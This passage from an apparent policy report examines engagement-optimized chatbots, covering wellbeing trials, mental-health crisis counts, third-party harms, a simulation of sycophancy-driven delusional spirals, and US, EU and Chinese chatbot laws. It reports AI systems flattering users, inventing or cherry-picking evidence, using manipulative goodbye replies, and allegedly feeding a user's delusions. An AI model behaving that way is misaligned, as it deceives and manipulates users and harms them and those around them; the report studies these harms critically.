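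The loneliness result is weaker than it looks, because lonely language hardly changed among the Replika users. Most of the difference came from a fall in the comparison groups, which the matching may have produced. The researchers matched Replika users with other Reddit users whose posts were just as lonely that year. If Replika users are lonely most of the time, many of their matches will have been lonelier than usual that year. As the matches' posts returned to normal, the Replika users would seem to have got worse by comparison. This effect, called regression to the mean, would explain less of the result for suicidal language, which did increase among the Replika users.

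A first post in a Replika forum is also a poor guide to when someone started using Replika. Some people probably posted because something had gone wrong. Replika removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, during the period the researchers studied. De Freitas describes separate research that found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health in users' Reddit posts after the change. Part of what Yuan and colleagues measured may therefore be distress at losing a companion. That would still be harm, but it would come from the product change rather than from daily chatting.

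Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people who use AI companions. The users described emotional support, a place to talk without being judged and more confidence with other people, but also discomfort, over-reliance and withdrawal. The interviews help explain how the same product could benefit one person and isolate another.

### Rare and severe harm

Averages can't show whether chatbots seriously harm a few people. By November 2025, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died.

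The month before, OpenAI had estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users a few months later, in early 2026. At those rates, about 640,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and nearly 1.4 million would show heightened attachment. In February 2025, when Phang and colleagues put the number of weekly users at over 400 million, the same rates would have meant about 280,000 and 600,000 people.

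Neither source shows how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. In any group of 910 million people, some will become manic or psychotic in a given week whether or not they use a chatbot, and many of them will keep using their usual products. OpenAI counted signs of crisis in conversations, whatever the cause. Measuring the chatbot's contribution would require knowing how many of the same people would have become ill without it.

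The count is also uncertain, because rare conditions are hard to detect accurately. Suppose 0.02% of users are in crisis, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 of the rest. It would report 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would be well. A classifier can also miss people in crisis, since they may not reveal it to a chatbot. The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, which depends on whether the same users show signs week after week.

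The newspaper's count has the opposite weakness. Reporters studied individual people closely and could see what the chatbot had written to them, so the cases are good evidence that conversations can feed a delusion. But reporters learn only of cases that become known, and we can't calculate a rate from 50 cases without knowing how many went unnoticed. A case history also can't show what would have happened to the same person without ChatGPT.

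Existing trials are far too small to show whether chatbots increase psychosis or mania. If 0.07% of people show signs of either in a given week, a trial with 981 participants would include, on average, fewer than one such person that week. To have a good chance of detecting that a chatbot had doubled that rate to 0.14%, researchers would need roughly 34,000 people in each group. Such a trial would also raise serious ethical problems, because researchers would be looking for people in danger.

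OpenAI is better placed to estimate the effect of one version of a chatbot against another. If its A/B test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, was large enough, the company could in principle have compared how often signs of a crisis appeared among users of HH and among everyone else. The externality argument depends on this kind of estimate, which the 0.07% figure can't provide.

### The difference between use and optimization

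Most of this research compares chatbot users with non-users, or heavy users with light users. The case against engagement optimization depends on a different comparison, between a chatbot tuned to bring people back and the same chatbot without the tuning. The results can differ because a chatbot can be harmful even without the tuning, or do good overall but less than it would without the tuning.

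| Trial | What the researchers varied | Effect on loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Slightly less lonely after two weeks, no change in broader wellbeing |
| UBC | A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal | Less lonely only with a fellow student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the topic | No significant difference |
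| Kirk and colleagues | How warm and eager for a relationship the chatbot was | No discernible difference |

Kirk and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison in their four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. They gave their 2,028 participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects over a month of short daily chats.

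The warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Both self-reported measures were about 6 points higher than with the cold versions, on a 100-point scale. People's mood also improved more right after each conversation with a warm version, but that advantage shrank over the month.

In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers described as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. It was one extra person for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

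Kirk and colleagues call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. The term is too strong for a pattern in people's ratings that came with no measurable loss of wellbeing. The result is more relevant to overuse. If a feature makes people want more of a product without leaving them any better off, the extra hours do little for them and take time away from whatever else they would have done.

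The topic of conversation also had a small effect. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to political ones. But the emotional conversations may not have done harm. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had chatted only once, those who discussed emotional topics were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the separate group.

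Warmth is also only one thing a company might change to raise retention, and Kirk and colleagues chose the levels of warmth themselves. A company that selected chatbot versions by return visits would keep whichever version produced the most, which might combine moderate warmth with better memory or a well-timed hint at the end of a conversation.

Chatbots appear to be moving toward the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that a score for relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28 on the scale they used to adjust their own chatbot, where 0 was its normal behavior and 1 was its warmest version. Attachment peaked at 0.5 on that scale. The trend doesn't show that companies were aiming for attachment, since training on user approval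 could have the same result.

Two other trials varied chatbot features relevant to engagement. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people spent 11% more time with the engaging voice than with the neutral one and had no worse outcomes. But the difference was only 36 seconds a day, so measurable harm would have been surprising. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial compared chatbots that agreed with users to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues list it among the studies that found limited evidence of any change in psychological wellbeing.

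No published trial appears to have compared the wellbeing of people given a chatbot version selected for retention with that of people given a version that was not. In 2023, Chai ran versions of both kinds but never measured its users' wellbeing. To detect an average effect on wellbeing as small as 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need answers from about 6,300 users of each version, or fewer than 1 in 70,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

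## Costs that fall on other people

A chatbot can harm the people around its users even when the users themselves are no worse off. These harms are externalities in the strict sense.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) look for such costs in users' human relationships and in society, and acknowledge that many of the causal links they propose are speculative. They count a person as harmed if that person is worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is the relevant one for engagement optimization, but few of the studies below make it.

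### Friends and family

The best evidence that chatbots can harm other people comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues, the final version of which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how willing people were to apologize, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behavior after a conflict. In two experiments with imagined disputes, participants who received flattering replies were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends than those whose replies agreed with the outside readers who had blamed them. Among people who discussed a real conflict of their own, a flattering chatbot lowered willingness by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale.

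One reason may be that, according to an early version of the paper, the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it.

This finding also weakens Coase's case for leaving such externalities to private bargaining. Friends and partners talk to settle the harms they cause each other, so a chatbot that makes one of them less willing to talk interferes with that bargaining.

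However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, and people may apologize later regardless of what they told a researcher. The researchers did not question the friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel. When they asked participants for real conflicts, they requested ambiguous ones, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had just discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than those who had talked to a neutral chatbot. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations. In their three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

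Users' reduced enjoyment of their friends is weak evidence of a cost to anyone else, because the users themselves bear that loss. People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, so their friends may not have noticed anything. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral chatbot.

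That last result and Cheng and colleagues' findings come from different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with replies that told people they were in the wrong. Some of the drop in willingness to apologize may therefore reflect the absence of useful criticism, which a neutral chatbot wouldn't have given either.

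Friends also lose out if a user chats instead of seeing them. Zhang and colleagues found a link between intense companion use and less time with others, but it may not be causal. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, describes participants who spent more and more time with their companions and less with friends. One woman felt that constant validation had made her less able to comfort and validate other people. That would harm those people directly, but it is one person's account.

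When a user spends time with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses company, but a user who cares about the friend already takes some of that loss into account. Suppose an evening together is worth $20 to the friend, and the user gives the friend's enjoyment half the weight of their own. The user then counts $10 of the friend's loss, and only the other $10 is external. People also see much less of their friends when they take up a hobby or have a baby, and few people think the government should correct for that. The case for correction is stronger if a company's design choices pull users away from other people, for example by making a companion chatbot act jealous when its user mentions a friend.

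Grief and unpaid care are much heavier burdens. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization that represents families, announced three lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite reports of spouses and friends who called emergency services when a user lost touch with reality. Relatives suffer in such cases, but it is uncertain how often the chatbot caused the crisis, and whether a version that the company had not tuned for approval or retention would have prevented it.

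### Treatment costs

When a chatbot contributes to a user's mental breakdown, insurers and taxpayers usually pay most of the hospital bill. Neither the user nor the company has reason to consider that cost when deciding how long to chat or how to train the model. Treatment also takes up doctors' time and hospital beds that other patients could have used.

The amount is unknown, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose chatbots cause one extra hospital stay a year for every 100,000 users, each stay costs $15,000, and the patient pays $1,500 of it. The cost to others is then $13,500 per stay, or 13.5 cents per user per year. For 1.2 billion users, the total is $162 million a year.

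If chatbots also prevented one hospital stay for every 100,000 users, by calming people or persuading them to see a doctor early, the net cost would be zero. No one has measured how many stays chatbots cause or how many they prevent, so we don't know whether they raise or lower health spending.

### Violence against other people

If a chatbot helps bring about an attack on someone, the harm to the victim is the clearest kind of externality.

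Several lawsuits allege this has happened. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew from the chief suspect's ChatGPT use that she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities.

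In November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. He had survived an alleged poisoning the year before (Hindustan Times, *'She didn’t act alone'*, 2026). Gates alleges that ChatGPT fueled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). He also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police (Daily Pioneer, *US man sues OpenAI*).

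These are allegations, and they differ in how much they have to do with engagement. Failing to warn the police is a monitoring failure that could happen even with a chatbot that never flattered anyone. The claim that ChatGPT fed a wife's suspicions about her husband is closer to sycophancy, but the court would still have to decide what she would have done without the chatbot.

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years, although the husband, Gates, survived. Ten accusations among more than a billion users suggest that such harm is very rare, but the count will miss cases nobody traced to a chatbot and include some where the chatbot made no difference.

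### Shared beliefs

A voter who believes something false about a tax proposal loses almost nothing by it, because one vote rarely decides an election. If millions of people share the mistake, everyone lives with the result. Anderson and colleagues argue that companies train and test chatbots on each user's satisfaction and rarely measure the effects on shared facts or polarization. A company could please all its users and still leave the public worse informed.

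The evidence so far on whether chatbots polarize their users is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. People who rely on the same few models may also pick up the same errors, so agreement isn't always an improvement. Chatbots could plausibly harm other people by shaping their users' views, but there is no good estimate of the damage and no evidence that engagement optimization makes it worse.

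### Losses that pass through prices

Some people lose money because of chatbots without any market failure. If a client replaces a $100 therapy session with a free chatbot, the therapist loses $100 of income, but the client keeps the $100 and the therapist has a free hour. Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality. It can be painful for the therapist, but it is a normal result of competition. A tax to protect therapists' incomes would make people pay more for something they find less useful.

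Replacing a therapist with a chatbot may still be a mistake for the client. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites earlier research in which some people replaced their therapist with an AI companion or lost the motivation to find a therapist. If they needed treatment, they bear the harm themselves.

When single people turn to AI partners, dating apps lose subscription revenue, but that effect works only through prices. People who are still looking for a partner also have fewer people to choose from, and no one compensates them for it. This second effect is a real spillover, though people who leave the apps to marry cause it too.

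### Benefits to other people

Chatbots also spare other people some costs. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning doesn't wake a friend, and an isolated parent who talks to one in the afternoon may need fewer calls from a daughter at work. Knox and colleagues list better relationships with other people among the possible benefits of AI companions.

The same effect can be a cost to one person and a benefit to another. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had already discussed their problem enough. A close friend might have wanted to hear about it, while an exhausted carer might be relieved not to. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people for two weeks, some took their questions to friends and colleagues, who may have enjoyed the contact or resented the interruptions.

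Researchers almost always question only the user, so they can't tell these cases apart. A trial could resolve much of this uncertainty by also asking a partner, friend or carer, at the start and end, how much time, support and worry their relationship with the user involved.

### The collective trap

People can also harm each other just by using the same product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people could choose to use a social media platform and still wish it didn't exist.

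Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value to a person of using a free platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off it. Economists usually measure the platform's value as the payment a person would need to quit alone:

*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

If people who stay off the platform feel left out, *u*(0, *X*) is negative, and subtracting it makes the platform seem more valuable. The measure then includes the benefit of escaping a problem that the platform created. Bursztyn and colleagues instead compare using the platform with a world where nobody uses it. They set the value of that world at zero, so the platform is worth just *u*(1, *X*).

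Researchers ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. To quit alone for four weeks, TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users wanted $47. The researchers then offered the option of having all participating students at the same university quit together. Given that option, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone quit, even without payment. On average, users were willing to pay $24 to have everyone quit TikTok and $6 to have everyone quit Instagram.

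These figures imply that being off the platform while others are on it costs a user about $79 for TikTok (55 + 24) and $53 for Instagram (47 + 6). Students who didn't use the platforms would pay fairly similar amounts to have the others quit, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Users most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which kept a large positive value even if everyone gave them up. The results therefore don't simply reflect dislike of technology companies or phones.

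The mass quitting never happened. It required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and the researchers didn't recruit that many at any university. Only about half of the people who started the surveys chose to take part, and they may have been unusually ready to quit. The TikTok result also depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether users would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, only 33% said yes.

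Companion chatbots probably don't create the same trap, because conversations with them are private and people who don't use them aren't left out. They could create a weaker trap if they made other people less available. In the UBC trial, students became less lonely by texting each other, which works only if another student wants to text. If most students preferred a chatbot, the rest might turn to one because they had nobody to text, though whether this happens is unknown.

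The evidence is much better for schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription for their child. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI freely later did nearly 20% worse on a reasoning test taken without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effects but were willing to pay just as much. Yet 57% of them said they would prefer that no students used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

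That looks like a trap, although the question about a world without AI was hypothetical. But it arises from competition between students, and a chatbot that wasn't designed to flatter users or bring them back would produce it too. Such a chatbot would also produce the trap described in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper. In its model, each person gains from using AI, but the material they produce with it degrades the data for training later models.

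The possibility of a trap also affects estimates of what chatbots are worth. *What is Generative AI Worth?* puts their value to American users at $172 billion a year, based on the $124.50 that the average user would want in exchange for giving up access for a month. Bursztyn and colleagues criticize this kind of measure. The measure is probably reasonable for someone who uses a companion chatbot for pleasure, but it may overstate the value to a student who would happily quit if classmates did too.

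### Beliefs, preferences and the welfare theorem

The standard case for leaving markets alone draws on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that AI threatens one of those conditions, because companies can use it to change people's beliefs and preferences without paying for the effect.

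To prove the theorem, suppose a different arrangement would make someone better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the goods each person gets in that arrangement must cost at least as much as what they buy now. The goods of anyone made better off must cost more, or that person would already have bought them. All the goods together would then be worth more at those prices than anything the economy can produce, which is impossible.

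That reasoning fails if a company can affect people's welfare outside the price system. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's baseless suspicions about a partner. Without this encouragement, the partner would be better off even if everyone bought the same things at the same cost, so a comparison of costs would miss the improvement.

Perrier calls such an effect an "autonomy externality" and shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee efficiency when one exists. The market outcome may still be efficient, but someone who defends it can't rely on the theorem until a tax, liability or regulation deals with the effect.

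The argument is sound but less radical than it may seem. As Perrier acknowledges, the original theorem already excludes unpriced external effects, and only the route through attention, beliefs and preferences is new. Perrier's example is a company that manipulates its own customers. Because they are parties to the transaction, the example fits an internality or an information failure better than a strict externality.

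Losses are harder to identify when people's preferences change. Suppose someone values an evening with friends at $20 and an evening with a chatbot at $10, and a year later the values have swapped. The person now chooses the chatbot and gets what they want. Willingness to pay can't be used to determine whether the change was a loss, because the result depends on whether we use the old values or the new ones. The theorem doesn't help either, since it takes preferences as given.

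### Classifying the harms

Damage to users' health, which proponents of taxes on attention often call an externality, is partly one, because insurers and taxpayers pay for some of the treatment. But a regulator that also calls the user's own suffering an externality can skip asking whether the user misjudged the harm or couldn't act on their own judgment.

In the earlier worked example, skipping that question would mean a levy of $4 an hour even if the user judged the harm correctly and the right levy was $1.

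Some harms to users come from a bad bargain with the company rather than from an externality. A user may not know that a company has tuned its chatbot to flatter, which is an information failure. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users lost something they had come to rely on and had little protection against the change. That is better described as a contract failure, and the natural remedy is advance notice or a promise of continuity.

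| Harm | Who bears it | Classification | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse or lost sleep that the user didn't foresee or couldn't resist | User | Internality | Tools for setting limits, better defaults, possibly a levy |
| Lost sleep that the user foresaw and accepted | User | Not a market failure | None |
| Hidden flattery or misleading messages | User | Information failure | Disclosure and independent testing |
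| Sudden loss of a companion | User | Contract failure | Notice and continuity terms |
| Lost company and unresolved quarrels | Friends and partners | Externality, partly offset by the user's concern for them | Less sycophantic design, private agreement |
| Grief and unpaid care | Family | Externality | Liability and safety rules |
| Treatment costs | Insurers and taxpayers | Externality | Repayment by the company or a levy |
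| Violence that a chatbot encouraged | Victims | Externality | Liability and safety rules |
| Less accurate shared beliefs | The public | Externality, if it occurs | Public testing and design rules |
| Pressure to use AI for schoolwork | Other students | Externality, but not from engagement optimization | Rules for a whole school |
| Fewer customers for therapists and dating apps | Competing businesses | Not a market failure | None |

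## Disclosure duties and design rules

Governments have mostly responded to engagement-optimized chatbots with rules about what companies must tell users and which features they may build. A notice that a chatbot is a machine corrects the mistaken belief that it is a person. Information about how a company trained its chatbot could help users discount flattery. Break reminders and usage limits help people who chat more than they meant to. Published data on engagement and harm would help regulators and buyers compare products.

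None of these measures makes a company pay for harm to third parties. In the earlier worked example, a person chatted for ten hours a week when five would have been best. If disclosure made them fully aware of the harm to themselves, they would stop at seven hours, and the weekly loss would fall from $12.50 to $2. That is still two hours too many, because other people and the company would bear the remaining costs.

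A cap of five hours a week would eliminate that person's loss. But it would cost $4.50 a week for someone who had judged the value of chatting correctly and for whom eight hours was the right amount. Disclosure is weaker than a cap but does less damage when the regulator misjudges the user.

### Does it help to know about flattery?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test whether knowing about sycophancy protects people from it. An ideal Bayesian updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

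In the model, a user starts 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their confidence. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and mentions one, and the user updates their belief. Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood.

The model has four levels of reasoning, each building on the one before:

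- **Level 0:** An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it accurately.
- **Level 1:** A naive user assumes that every reply comes from an impartial chatbot.
- **Level 2:** A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the naive user's stated opinion, and makes up evidence if necessary. It does this in a share π of its replies and is impartial in the rest.
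- **Level 3:** An informed user knows how the sycophantic chatbot works but not the value of π. They estimate it from the replies while also trying to work out whether vaccines are safe.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the falsehood, an outcome they call a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

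Naive users almost never spiraled with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did when every reply was sycophantic. Even making 10% of replies sycophantic significantly raised the rate. A chatbot that made up evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that made it up to please the user, so flattery did more harm than false information alone.

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still choose which of two pieces to report. When a user says vaccines are dangerous, at least one piece agrees with them 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), although only 40% of all the evidence does. When the user says vaccines are safe, the chatbot reports evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²).

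If the user's confidence in the falsehood is *p*, a fully sycophantic but truthful reply therefore supports the falsehood with probability 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*), which exceeds one half once *p* passes about 71%. Each supporting reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, so three in a row take a naive user from 50% to 77%. From there, further replies tend to strengthen the false belief. With these settings, fewer than 1% of naive users would ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood with an impartial chatbot. About 15% would if they chatted for long enough with one that always chose the most flattering truth.

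Informed users spiraled much less often. With a chatbot that made up evidence, their rate of spiraling was significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 10% and 50%. The rate fell when π was 60% or more, because constant flattery is easy to detect. With a truthful chatbot, it stayed above the baseline at every π of 20% or more. Informed users were therefore more vulnerable to selective truth than to made-up evidence, which suggests that warnings about flattery will become less useful as chatbots become more accurate. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies.

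The paper concludes that informing users would help but would not eliminate the problem. Its model favors disclosure more than its title suggests. Informed users understand the chatbot correctly, so when they are 99% sure of something, they are wrong only about one time in 100. Averaged over all values of π, no more than about 1% of them can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, though even a small percentage of a billion users is a lot of people.

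Real users may do much worse than this, because nobody keeps a running estimate of a chatbot's sycophancy, and a line in the terms of service wouldn't tell users how the chatbot selects evidence. The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because its users have no doctor, friend or newspaper to consult and keep chatting for 100 rounds about a single question.

The evidence from real users is not very encouraging. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling. They also cite several studies in which some people who noticed flattery became more skeptical, while others accepted or welcomed it. A warning about flattery can't correct users who already recognize it, and it may do little for those who want to believe the chatbot.

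A sycophancy score for each model would be more useful than a general warning, because users wouldn't have to work out π for themselves and companies would have a reason to compete on honesty. Belgroun and colleagues have proposed a related idea, a letter-grade label for apps. But a single grade reflects average behavior, so a model that manipulates only a few vulnerable users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could still earn a good grade.

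### Labels and break reminders

Most people who open a companion app already know they will be talking to a machine. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that users can know this and still experience a chatbot's replies as genuine care. They consider one-time disclosure inadequate because dependence builds over many conversations, and they recommend "protective friction", meaning features that interrupt that buildup.

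In a 2024 paper, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that people felt more heard after reading AI-written replies than human-written ones, but that labeling a reply as AI reduced this feeling. Feeling heard seems to be the main way companion chatbots relieve loneliness, so frequent labels might weaken users' attachment but also take away some of the comfort.

Reminders could also hurt the people lawmakers most want to protect. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the health effects of technology, have warned that telling isolated people their companion isn't human may deepen their distress. The risk is plausible, particularly if the message appears during a crisis, but it needs testing. A trial could compare reminders with different timing and wording, and measure distress as well as minutes of use.

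Laws usually require a reminder every three hours, which makes both the benefits and the risks small. Even on Character.AI, people averaged at most about an hour and a half a day, so most users would rarely see a reminder. Someone who checks every decision with a chatbot for a few minutes at a time would never see one.

Timing matters too, because a break reminder reaches people when they are already absorbed in a conversation, and they can dismiss it with a tap. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the limits that worked were ones people set for themselves a day ahead. The evidence for self-set limits is stronger than for break reminders, although nobody has yet shown that they work as well for chatbots.

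### The first companion laws

California and New York passed the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT would have trouble qualifying for that exemption because people also use it for many other purposes.

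Under SB 243, a company must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always give the notice and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

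From July 2027, companies must report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services and what they do about suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report time spent, retention or the results of A/B tests, so the reports may not show whether a company chose a more flattering model because it brought users back. The law also allows injured people to sue.

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. Section 1702, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires companies to tell both adults and children that they are not talking to a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

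New York's definition of a companion is much narrower than California's. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system qualifies only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Article 47 also exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or greater efficiency. The maker of a general assistant could plausibly claim this exemption, even though many more people seek emotional support from assistants than from products sold as companions.

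The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*, 2025). The fine depends on how long a company breaks the rules, not on how much harm it does, so a company that displays every notice on time owes no fine even if its chatbot harms users' families.

### From notices to design

Newer laws regulate how chatbots behave, mostly with children. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought its restrictions on minors' use were too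 broad.

New York went further with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. The law adds Article 48, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, including general assistants. An assistant is exempt only if it is available solely for a listed purpose, such as research or customer service, and, in most cases, can't respond on other topics.

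The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, several of which cover the methods described earlier for keeping users. With minors, a chatbot may not flatter, make emotional appeals, claim a personal relationship, ask unprompted questions about feelings or encourage secrecy. It may not use personal information that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to make the company give up its profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

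One item on the list mentions engagement directly, prohibiting outputs that optimize it in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. Because this clause depends on the guardrails a company already has, it may have the least effect where guardrails are weakest. The ban on flattery doesn't have this problem, since it applies whatever the company's motive or methods.

The wording will cause problems, though. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum as saying that several categories are broad or undefined. It is unclear whether telling a 15-year-old that an essay is good counts as flattery. The memory rule could stop a homework assistant from remembering that a student has dyslexia, which would make it less helpful without making it less addictive.

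Several other measures are in force or under discussion:

| Measure | Status | Main provision on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Chinese rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use, and no obstacles to leaving |
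| GUARD Act | US federal bill | No companion chatbots for anyone under 18 |
| CHAT Act | US federal bill | Parental consent before minors use companion chatbots |
| CHATBOT Act | US federal bill, introduced in April 2026 | Parents can set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications |

The EU's disclosure duty hardly affects companion apps, since it is usually obvious that their characters are AI. Goutbeek considers existing EU rules on companions insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. The Chinese draft would address engagement more directly by barring companies from designing chatbots to create emotional dependence or replace human contact.

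By the end of July 2026, more than 30 American states had considered chatbot laws and 16 had passed them, according to JCOTS. The laws focus on children for political as well as moral reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety, and several states wrote their bills to fit the exception. Adults can misjudge chatbots too, and the participants in nearly all the trials discussed earlier were adults.

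### Banning particular tactics

A narrower approach is to ban specific ways of keeping people in a conversation, such as manipulative replies to goodbyes. Most people who stayed in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments still wanted to leave, so banning these replies would take away little that users value. A regulator could check compliance from outside the company by saying goodbye to its chatbot a few hundred times.

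Article 48 covers only some of these tactics. It prohibits emotional appeals, such as a companion begging a teenager to stay, but a companion that hints it has one more thing to say may not break any of the twelve rules. New York may have banned a tactic that drives users away, which competition already discourages, and left alone the one that kept people longest. The attorney general can add features to the list, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

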